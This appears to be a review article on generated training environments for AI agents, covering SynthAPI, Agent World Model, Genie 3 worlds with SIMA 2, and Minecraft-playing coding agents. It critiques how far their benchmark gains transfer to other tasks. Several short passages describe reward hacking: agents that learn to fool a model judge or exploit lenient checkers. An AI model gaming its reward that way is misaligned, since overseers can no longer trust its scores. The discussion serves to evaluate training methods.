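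High scores on a generator's problems don't reliably predict how well training will transfer to other tasks. Sileo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks by having it imitate correct answers. Tasks it mastered completely transferred no better than others, and tasks it partly learned transferred best. They suggest that mastery may sometimes mean only that the model has learned a small set of possible answers. In a single, separate reinforcement-learning run, training on Reasoning Gym lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they suspect the training was unstable.

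### New ability or ability drawn out

Higher scores on outside benchmarks may only mean that training has made the model more consistent at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is usually the case. The paper uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

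Suppose a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, they found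 sound reasoning behind at least one answer to 24 of them.

These models had trained on fixed collections of problems, so the study does not directly test endless generators. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on four types of logic puzzle, then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 16% of them before the puzzle training and 36% after.

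Part of that gain came from the first stage, in which the model imitated a stronger model's solutions to the puzzles, raising its score to 23%. Yue and colleagues agree that imitating a stronger model can add new ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning then brought the score to 29%, and a version with a bonus for unusual correct solutions brought it to 36%. Ordinary training also made the model about 70% less likely to try a tentative idea and 80% less likely to back out of a failed one, and the bonus largely prevented this. These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning never widens the range of problems a model can solve, but they don't refute it, because 32 attempts may be too few for the earlier model to catch up.

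*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) makes a stronger claim about models that work with images. After training on synthetic spatial problems, the models solved some that they could not solve before training, however many attempts they were given. The skill carried over to real maps, but success there also depended on other things, such as understanding what the map showed.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a long solution is the product of the chances at each step. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, and learn from having solved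 it. On this account, an adaptive generator could extend what a model can do by making its existing skills more reliable on ever longer problems.

RLVE's results do not settle the dispute. On five of the six benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues report the average success rate of single attempts, which would rise whichever side is right. Comparing success over hundreds of attempts per problem, before and after training on the 400 environments, would be more informative.

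### Models that invent their own problems

Writing 400 environments by hand takes a lot of work, some of which language models can do. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was given about 100 keywords and wrote eight environments per keyword, each with a generator and a checker. After automatic checks, 418 remained. Training on them raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BBH from 65.9% to 75.2%. When the same model supplied answers worked out in words instead of code, the score reached only 68.8%, probably because more of the answers were wrong. Zeng and colleagues had also tried having models write environments, but without human help the models struggled to produce clear questions, varied problems and reliable checkers.

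In *self-play*, used in systems such as Absolute Zero (2025), the model helps to make the problems it learns from. It can set harder problems as it improves, so in principle neither the supply nor the difficulty has a fixed limit. Zeng and colleagues chose hand-built environments partly because a model may write faulty problems or checkers and then learn from its own mistakes. Xu and colleagues add that a model's ability limits how hard its problems can be, and that the problems may drift until every problem is too easy or too hard. *SPADE* (2026), which applies self-play to environments that run as programs, cites evidence that simple self-training soon stops producing gains, and treats this as a reason to adapt the difficulty.

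## SynthAPI: office and shopping software written by a language model

Each RLVE problem ends with a single answer, while office work usually takes many steps in software, and each step can change the records that later steps depend on. To train agents for such work, researchers now have language models write complete imitation apps, such as an online shop or a messaging service, along with tasks to carry out in them and programs that check the results. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes SynthAPI, a system that generates such apps, tasks and checking programs. The team trained 849 models on different mixtures of its tasks to find out what sort of variety helps an agent use unfamiliar software.

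### What the language model writes

A language model can provide a training environment in two ways, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish in a survey. It can play the part of the software and make up a response to every action, or it can write a program that produces the responses. Made-up responses may contradict one another, so that an item is still in the basket after the agent has removed it. A program with a database keeps its records straight, and SynthAPI takes this approach. Its writer is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, which works in seven steps:

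1. It names an app, for example a shop, and lists what a user can do there, such as returning an item or applying a promotional code.
2. It designs a database, with record types for products, addresses, baskets, orders and so on.
3. It writes the tools, which are Python functions that read or change those records.
4. It picks up a few of the listed activities and writes a task, such as buying a red mug.
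5. It writes a checker, a program that inspects the database and decides whether the task is done.
6. It fills the database with what the task needs (a red mug for sale and a user account) and then adds distracting records, such as similar products.
7. It writes a reference solution, a program that completes the task with the same tools.

A task with its starting database is one level, and each app is a separate kind of environment.

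The agent receives the instruction and a few details about the user. It acts by writing short pieces of Python, and has to look up which tools exist and how they work. It has up to 32 steps, and succeeds only if it declares the task finished and the checker confirms it.

### Filtering out tasks that cannot be done

The Kinetix generator could not tell whether a physics puzzle was solvable. SynthAPI can, because every task comes with a solution to try. If v is the checker (1 for done, 0 for not done), Db⁰ the starting database and π* the reference solution, a task survives only if

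v(Db⁰) = 0 and v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1.

The checker must reject the untouched database, which removes tasks that are already complete and checkers that accept anything. It must also accept the database after the reference solution has run, which removes tasks that the tools cannot complete and checkers that reject a correct result.

Some faults still get through, because the same language model writes the task, the checker and the solution. Suppose the task is to order a red mug, but the checker accepts an order for any mug. The checker rejects the untouched database and accepts the solution's order, so the task is kept, but an agent that orders a blue mug also gets the reward.

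Other generators filter differently. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent attempt each task five times and keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests the software itself. One language model makes 100 calls to an app's tools, including mistaken ones such as trying to delete a file that does not exist, and another inspects the code and the results. *EnvScaler* discards any app that behaves correctly less than 85% of the time.

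Even so, generated software often has bugs. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models review 100 environments from their own generator, Agent World Model, and 100 from EnvScaler. The models found bugs in at least 74% of the environments from each generator, and judged that bugs blocked 12 to 14% of Agent World Model's tasks and 47 to 57% of EnvScaler's. The comparison comes from the makers of one of the systems, and the reviewing models may have made mistakes, but the results suggest that a generator's task count can include many tasks that no agent could finish.

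### Four controls and one teacher

SynthAPI has four controls:

- A, the number of apps;
- T, the number of tasks per app;
- S, the number of starting databases for each task;
- D, the amount of data in each database, where 1 is the minimum the task needs and higher values add batches of distracting records.

The total number of tasks is N = A × T × S, where the same instruction with a different database counts as a new task. In all, Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks across 64 apps with 10,472 tools.

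The checkers would allow reinforcement learning, but running it hundreds of times would have cost too much. Instead, the researchers had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempt each task up to four times and recorded its first success. They then trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate the recordings.

The researchers fixed each mixture of tasks before training began and did not adjust the difficulty to the learner's results. The study therefore tests the effect of variety, not rising difficulty. More distracting data makes a task harder, but the amount stayed the same throughout a run. The stronger model also limited how difficult the tasks could be, since a task it failed four times never entered training.

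### Why more apps win only at larger budgets

A researcher can spread a fixed number of tasks over many apps or concentrate them in a few. With 512 tasks, for example, each app gets 64 tasks if there are 8 apps, but only 8 if there are 64. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks in total, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Szot and colleagues suggest that a small set of tools and record types gives faster gains at first.

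Gains from training on a few apps eventually level off, before the tasks have covered everything in those apps. Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's tools.

More starting databases per task followed the same pattern. One was best with up to 512 tasks, two with 512 to 4,096, and four beyond that. Distracting data also helped most when there were many tasks. Szot and colleagues combined these results in one formula for the expected score:

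P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other constants are fitted separately for each size of model. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the number of apps, the number of databases per task and the amount of data. The second is the share of that ceiling the model reaches, which rises with the number of tasks per app.

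With the constants for the 9-billion-parameter model, one database per task and D = 2, the formula gives these predictions:

| Total tasks | Apps × tasks per app | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 × 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 × 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 8 × 512 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 64 × 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The 64-app model has a higher ceiling than the 8-app model, but with 512 tasks it is too far below that ceiling to benefit. With 4,096 tasks, the 8-app model has almost reached its ceiling, so more tasks in those apps would add little.

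The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the three quarters of runs that used the least computation, then predicting the scores of the rest. Its average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that counted only the total number of tasks. Some of the predicted runs used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit.

However, the predicted score comes only partly from an outside test. It averages a model's progress on two tests, scaled so that 0 is the model's score before training and 1 is the best score any model in the study achieved. One test is AppWorld, another group's benchmark, in which an assistant carries out everyday tasks across nine apps. The other consists of 100 tasks in four withheld SynthAPI apps. The formula's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it would predict scores on an unrelated benchmark.

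The basic pattern also appeared with another generator. Szot and colleagues drew tasks from SimSAT, a collection in which a language model makes up the tools' responses. With 128 to 512 tasks, using 32 apps generally gave worse results than using 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks it gave better results than using 16.

### From withheld apps to outside benchmarks

The recommended mix has 64 apps, 128 tasks per app, four databases per task and the most distracting data. Szot and colleagues compared it with a task-heavy mix of 32 apps, 1,024 tasks per app, one database per task and less distracting data. Both mixes contain 32,768 tasks, counting a task once for each of its databases. A larger run made four passes through the full collection, which is 14 times the size of either mix.

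Besides AppWorld, they used two outside benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the mix. BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, here over several turns. ASTRA-Bench tests personal-assistant tasks that depend on information about the user. The following success rates are for the 27-billion-parameter model, with AppWorld's harder set of tasks:

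| Test | Before training | Task-heavy mix | Recommended mix | Larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAPI's withheld apps | 20.0% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| AppWorld | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 81.5% |
| BFCL | 54.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 80.2% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 82.3% |

With the recommended mix, training raises the model's score by 48.0 points on the withheld apps, 12.6 on AppWorld and 7.1 on BFCL, and lowers it by 0.9 on ASTRA-Bench. The model had more room to improve on the withheld apps, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because training also removed a larger share of its failures there (60%, compared with 33% on AppWorld and 16% on BFCL). The drop on ASTRA-Bench is small enough to be chance.

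The withheld apps test agents on a new kind of environment, but the same language model wrote them from the same prompts as the training apps, so an agent can benefit from knowing how that model tends to design software.

AppWorld was made independently, but it is also closely related to the training. SynthAPI copies its style of interaction, in which the agent writes Python and looks up tools, and AppWorld scores helped determine the recommended mix. But AppWorld tasks can combine information from several apps, which the agent had not practised because every SynthAPI training task stays within one app.

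Training on either SynthAPI mix gave the 27-billion-parameter model most of its gains. On AppWorld, the recommended mix beat the task-heavy one by only 0.3 points for that model, but by 6.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The mixes differ in apps, databases and distracting data, so this comparison can't show how much the extra apps contributed.

The larger run raised the AppWorld score by another 7.4 points but hardly changed the score on the withheld apps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AppWorld score rose from 45.0% to 66.4%, while the score on the withheld apps fell from 56.0% to 53.0%. A three-point fall on 100 tasks may be chance, but a researcher who had looked only at the withheld apps would have missed the large improvement on AppWorld.

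### Agent World Model: practice by trial and error

The SynthAPI models learned only by imitating successful attempts. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning in Agent World Model. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, for about 57 cents per environment. The team trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 tasks in 526 of these environments. A language model judged the attempts, using a program that compared the database before and after each one.

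The training did not match tasks to the agent's ability. On 24% of the tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model never fully succeeded during training, so it received at most the 0.1 reward for partial success. *EnvSched (2026)* addresses this kind of wasted training by selecting informative and varied tasks from an existing pool as training proceeds.

The three main tests used outside benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8% to 65.9% on BFCL, from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench (which involves conversations with customers), and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe (which uses real online services). On BFCL, the gain was 26.7 points for tasks that need the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points for those that need the most.

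A later test casts doubt on much of the BFCL gain. Dong, Lu and colleagues ran the same trained model on a newer version of BFCL, and it scored 90.2% on one set of simple questions, the same as the untrained model. On the corresponding set, Wang and colleagues had measured a rise from 59.6% to 80.4%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models had to reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. The untrained model may have had trouble with this format, in which case much of the gain came from learning it. The τ²-bench result is better supported, because Dong, Lu and colleagues also found a gain of about eight points.

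Wang and colleagues also varied the number of environments used to train the 4-billion-parameter model. Training on 10 environments made the model worse, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Each environment has only ten tasks, so the 10-environment run included at most 100 tasks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding environments from the effect of adding tasks.

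### Agent-World: tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses

Agent-World, from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, is a separate system despite its similar name. It has 1,978 environments, based on descriptions of real software services, and fills their databases with information from the web. One method of making tasks starts with a random walk through an environment's tools, in which one tool's output often supplies the next tool's input. A language model then writes a request that requires that sequence. The generator makes tasks harder by lengthening the walk, using tools with less obvious connections and removing hints about which tools to use.

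Agent-World also adapts to the agent, in rounds:

1. The generator writes new tasks for a sample of environments, five from each of 20 categories, and the agent attempts them.
2. A second language model studies the failures, identifies the weakest environments and describes what the agent gets wrong.
3. The generator expands those environments' databases and writes tasks aimed at these weaknesses.
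4. The agent trains on the new tasks, and the next round begins.

Two rounds raised a 14-billion-parameter agent from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL, and from 29.5% to 38.1% on the database tasks in another outside benchmark, MCP-Mark. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The same procedure also helped a model that had trained on EnvScaler, by 2.4 and 5.6 points on the same tests. (For τ²-bench, the paper's table and text give different figures.)

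This is the clearest evidence among these systems that adapting the tasks can help on outside benchmarks. However, Dong, Lu and colleagues compared each round with the one before, not with the same amount of extra training on ordinary new tasks, so more practice of any kind might have produced part of the gain. Their agents had also imitated 40,000 recordings from a stronger model before reinforcement learning began.

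Increasing the number of training environments from none to nearly 2,000 also raised the average score on four selected parts of the outside benchmarks from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest gains between 10 and 500 environments. The web search score in BFCL rose from 7% to 47%, but the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on simple questions fell from 90.2% before training to 83.3% after.

### Do new rules matter more than new tasks?

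Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that general agents need new rules more than new tasks. The rules determine which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. If a shop's tools never change, an agent can learn one fixed way of using them, even if it has to buy many different items. When the tools or their effects change, the agent has to find out how the new software works. Zhang and colleagues present no experiment to support their argument, and they accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work with the same software.

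The SynthAPI results support this only in part. Adding apps helps more than adding tasks once there are thousands of tasks, but with a few hundred, agents do better by practising more in fewer apps. New databases also help, although they don't change an app's tools or rules. In the formula, doubling the number of databases per task raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the number of apps. Learning to find the right record among unfamiliar data seems useful in its own right.

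He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested the argument more directly. They separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task, and fitted the curve L = K·D^(−α) + L∞, where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate and D is the quantity they varied. A larger α means each doubling helps more. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the environments removes about 25% of the loss that more environments could remove, and doubling the tasks removes about 16% of the loss that more tasks could remove. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped.

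They then separated new rules from new *worlds*, meaning a different app, website or software project with its own contents. The α was 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for new rules within the same world, about the same as for new tasks. The exception was mathematics and coding, which had only one world and where new rules alone gave the 0.41. The experiment supports training on more environments, but in most of the areas tested the main benefit came from new worlds, where contents and rules change together. A new SynthAPI app is also a new world, which may be why adding apps works well.

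This seems to conflict with SynthAPI's finding that fewer apps worked better at small budgets, but the two experiments tested different things. He and colleagues varied one quantity at a time and kept the others plentiful, with 256 environments or 10,240 tasks. Szot and colleagues divided a fixed number of tasks among the apps, so every new app left fewer tasks for the others.

The number of environments can also overstate their variety. *AgentMercury (2026)* reports a training set of 3,200 tasks from 2,313 business environments, yet most tasks in its wider collection closely resemble another task there. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis (2026)*, language models that invent software without constraints often produce similar environments. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling (2026)* adds that the usual measures of variety compare descriptions and subjects,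 which may reveal little about the abilities an agent learns.

An experiment with EnvScaler fits that concern. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by how closely the descriptions resembled those in BFCL, then trained one model on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. The two models improved by about the same amount. They had probably learned ways of using tools that apply across subjects, which a comparison of descriptions doesn't capture.

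The newest systems start from records of real software in use to get more realistic variety. *Terrarium* (2026) combines web searches with recordings of an agent operating a real application. In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that tools built around an invented database often differ from real ones, and that the resulting tasks seldom involve more than one environment. They collected recorded tool calls, linked two tools when one call used a result from the previous one or acted on the same object, and generated tasks that follow these links across apps.

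Training on ToolSpace raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score on seven outside benchmarks from 23.0% to 41.0% with imitation learning, and to 43.2% with reinforcement learning. It also raised GLM-5.2's average from 44.6% to 56.6%, about level with Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.2 had been SynthAPI's teacher model. Links taken from recorded use clearly worked better than links a language model had judged plausible.

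## SIMA 2 and Genie 3: worlds produced by a learned model

SynthAPI's language model writes a program that runs the app. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) is instead a neural network that produces a world directly, as a stream of images, while someone moves through it. DeepMind has used these worlds to test and train SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games. In principle, agents could now practise in any place a person can describe, but it is harder to tell whether they have succeeded because no program defines the rules.

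### Predicting the next image

A *world model*, as Google's *Project Genie* defines it, simulates an environment by predicting how it changes and how actions affect it. A hand-written maze generator instead stores the position of every wall and applies fixed rules, such as keeping an agent in place when it steps into a wall. It then draws a picture from that record.

Genie 3 works directly with pictures. It takes a text prompt, the images so far and the user's actions, and predicts what the user should see next:

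xₜ₊₁ ~ p(x | prompt, x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ),

where x is an image and a is an action. If the user walks towards a wall, the next image shows the wall slightly closer, because the network has learned that this usually happens. It produces 24 images a second and draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. That is about 1,440 images. If the user turns away from a house and then looks back, the house is still there only if the network reproduces it from those images.

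This approach makes it very easy to create varied worlds. XLand's designers had to program every kind of object, whereas a Genie user can create a sweet shop or a forest by typing a description. While exploring, the user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls these "promptable world events".

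### How long the worlds hold together

Genie 2, the previous version, allowed about 10 to 20 seconds of interaction, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). DeepMind described Genie 3's worlds as consistent for several minutes. Jackson lists other limits in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Genie 3 could not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and it usually garbled written text unless the prompt specified the wording. Agents in its worlds could not respond properly to every event, or to one another.

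In October 2026, DeepMind announced Genie 4, a successor to Genie 3. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes more advanced physics, more natural human movement and sound. Citing The Verge, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) that scenes stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the public version of Genie 3.

Genie 4 also uses Google's Gemini models, one of which plans events while the world is running. If a stove catches fire in a simulated kitchen, smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should come on and people should react. A network that only predicts images may lose track of such a sequence. The planning model should make events more orderly, but it doesn't store the position of every object as a game engine does. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds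 you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), which gives the example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the user returns to it.

### How SIMA 2 learned to play

*SIMA 2* (2025), by DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model. The agent sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would, and gets no hidden information from the game. It takes instructions in ordinary language and can reason in words before it acts. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one.

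Most of its training did not use generated worlds. The team trained it on three research simulators and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, in three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that it would keep its general abilities.
2. It also learned from a smaller set of recordings to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue.
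3. It practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that people had suggested and a program could check. The team removed tasks that people could not finish in the time allowed.

SIMA 2's variety therefore came mainly from games that professional designers had made, and its difficulty did not follow the agent's results.

### Practised games and unfamiliar ones

On the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and nearly as often as people who had played the games before. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people often ran out of time. The team also reports human scores without the limit, which are higher.

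Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the same environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. But the training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 15% on a mathematics benchmark and about 20% on a science one. These losses are large enough to matter to anyone who wants one model for everything, though the SIMA Team calls them modest.

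The team tested SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, neither of which it had played before. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 attempted 50 types of task from an existing benchmark and completed 26 of them at least once, while SIMA 1 completed two. These are outside tests, since other companies made the games, but ASKA has much in common with the training games, including crafting, building and combat. Minecraft looks very different, but Gemini's training data probably included a great deal of text about it.

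The team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer. This comparison applies only to people's first few tasks, because they had learned the basics of a game after two or three. People also tended to fail by running out of time, while SIMA 2 tended to fail by exploring badly.

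Two other results are demonstrations, with no success rate. In The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person told it what to do at each stage. It read on-screen prompts to work out how to use an unfamiliar suction tool. In photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, it walked to places that the researchers named. These examples show that the agent can sometimes cope with scenes very unlike its training games.

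### Setting its own tasks and marking its own work

SIMA 2 can also practise without human recordings. One Gemini model uses the current scene to propose a task that the agent can probably manage. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent finished the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The first model can also use the scores to propose more tasks for skills on which the agent does poorly, which is a form of adaptive difficulty.

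The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, its average score was above 50 on every task, and its overall average passed that of experienced human players. This doesn't necessarily make SIMA 2 the better player, because the same Gemini judge scored both, and only SIMA 2 had spent several rounds learning what the judge rewards.

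The evidence was better when Gemini also chose the tasks, because the game provided an independent check. With a person guiding it through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, the agent got much further after its self-directed practice than before, and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA requires the right materials for a shelter, regardless of how the judge scores the attempt.

The team then repeated the procedure in Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in natural scenes on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. Genie 3 made both sets of worlds, so the natural scenes tested SIMA 2 on a new kind of world, but not on worlds from outside the generator. Most of the tasks involved finding the way to something.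 The team also did not compare SIMA 2 with an agent that had practised for equally long in ordinary games, so any extra practice might have helped as much.

### When the world and the judge can both be wrong

In the maze experiments, the program recorded which cell contained the exit and whether the agent had reached it. In Genie 3, the judge has only the video, so it may mistake a red flower for a mushroom and reward a failure. The generated world may also contain errors. A mushroom may vanish when the agent looks away, causing a sensible search to fail, or a wall may give way when the agent pushes against it, which may teach the agent to walk into walls.

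Training makes errors in judging more serious, because the agent learns to do whatever earns a high score. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts before training and 100 after it. These invented figures show two ways for its measured success to rise from 34% to 48%:

| | Before training | After, if the agent improved | After, if it learned to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 40 | 20 |
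| Real successes the judge accepts | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 16 | 12 | 30 |
| Measured success | 34% | 48% | 48% |

The scores alone can't distinguish the last two columns. Scores in the Genie experiment also rose on tasks the agent had not practised, but if the judge overrates a habit in a city, it may overrate it in a forest too. The team had checked the judge's scores against people's preferences, but only on a small sample. The team used five human raters per video for some of the commercial games, and the same method would work for videos from Genie.

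SynthAPI has a similar weakness, because one language model writes both the task and its checker. But a SynthAPI checker is a program that anyone can read and rerun on the same database.

Another way to check a learned world is to test the agent in the environment it imitates. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) did this for Minecraft. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone, without practising in the real game. It practised by reinforcement learning inside a learned version, where a second network scored its success, and could then obtain diamonds in the real game. If the learned version had badly misrepresented mining or crafting, the agent should have failed there. This check works only when the learned world imitates an existing environment, so it can't be used for an invented sweet shop.

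### Four coding agents finish Minecraft

An earlier version of Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond in Minecraft, Scientific American reported, while an expert takes 20 to 30 minutes. Diamonds come fairly early in the game. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on SIMA 2, told the magazine that a bigger target was to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy.

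In October 2026, four general-purpose coding agents that were not built for Minecraft beat the game in a randomly generated world (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). Their only instructions about the game were one paragraph that told them to defeat the dragon and left them to divide the work. They took 27 hours and 14 minutes, about 800 times as long as a Genie 4 scene stays coherent. The bridges, chests and portals they built had to stay in place throughout, and Minecraft's own generator and rules ensured that they did.

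Each agent wrote short programs, such as one to walk somewhere and dig up all the iron nearby, and then read a text report of what had happened instead of looking at the screen. The agents used Mineflayer, a standard open-source library that can move a player, dig and craft but includes no strategy. Before the win they wrote 2,783 programs, about 22% of which ended in an error, and their players died 605 times, about once every three minutes.

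Some of their solutions took planning. To find the underground fortress that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes, which fly towards the fortress, from different places. It recorded their paths and calculated where they crossed. That point was 1.3 km from their village and 43 metres from the right room. Another agent drowned on the way there while carrying all twelve eyes they needed. Two agents told a teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and the teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before then.

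Killing the dragon took nearly 14 hours. It kept returning to full health, and one agent pointed out only about 21 hours into the run that crystals on nearby towers were healing it. This is a well-known fact about the game, so the model had probably seen it in training but failed to use it. The agents then climbed pillars of dirt to destroy all ten crystals, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after destroying the last one.

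### Where the competence came from

The run shows that a model can do well at a long and varied task without training designed for it. The model's knowledge of the game and its programming skill came from general training. Its instructions were to check the result of each action, but they were the same for every environment and contained no strategy for the game. This combination seems to have worked better for deciding what to do next than years of practice inside Minecraft did for earlier, specialised agents.

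The SIMA 2 results suggest that such knowledge isn't enough for playing from the screen. The Gemini models of 2025 had also learned a lot about games, but without gameplay training they almost always failed when they had to play from images with a keyboard and mouse. The Minecraft agents avoided that problem because Mineflayer reported exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind solid rock, and planned their walking routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen remains much harder. Practice in generated worlds may therefore matter most for skills that text barely describes, such as steering, aiming and judging distances.

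The run also doesn't show that general models can do without generated environments. Gemini 4's general training may have included reinforcement learning on generated problems or software, and we can't tell from this experiment how much that contributed compared with what the model learned from text. The test also differs from AdA's, because AdA's agent had to discover hidden rules by experiment, while Gemini already knew Minecraft's rules.

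This was also a single run, on the Easy setting, where monsters do less damage. A set-up that wins only 5% of the time could still win on its first attempt, so one win is weak evidence of reliability. It also doesn't show whether four agents were better than one. In September 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent had already killed the dragon on the Normal setting, though it had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. Running the Gemini team in 20 random worlds would measure how often it wins, and would cost roughly $10,000 at the list price of about $520 a run. Changing the game's recipes and monsters would test how well the agents cope when what they have read about Minecraft is wrong.

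## What a score on the generator's own levels can and cannot show

Further Minecraft runs would still test the Gemini agents only in worlds from Minecraft's generator. Most of the scores in the eight cases have a similar limit, because the test levels share more with the training levels than a reader might expect from their number. The scoring method can also mislead, and an agent can do well on every generated level while pursuing the wrong goal.

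### How far each test went

For one system from each case, the table gives a test close to the training conditions and a much more distant one.

| System | Nearest test | Result | Farthest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs, adaptive difficulty | Unseen generated levels | 57% won | Five human-designed levels | 0% won |
| POET | The walker's own course | Solved | Other courses from the same run | No walker solved most of them |
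| ACCEL | 12 test mazes | 88–90% solved | Mazes of 101 by 101 cells | 7–8% solved |
| XLand agent | Unseen generated tasks | Some reward on 95% | 42 hand-made tasks | Some reward on 86% |
| Robot hand turning a block | Simulated trials | 46.7 of 50 targets | Physical trials | 32.0 of 50 targets |
| RLVE | 50 withheld types of problem | Rose with each larger training collection | Six outside benchmarks | Up 3.37 points on average |
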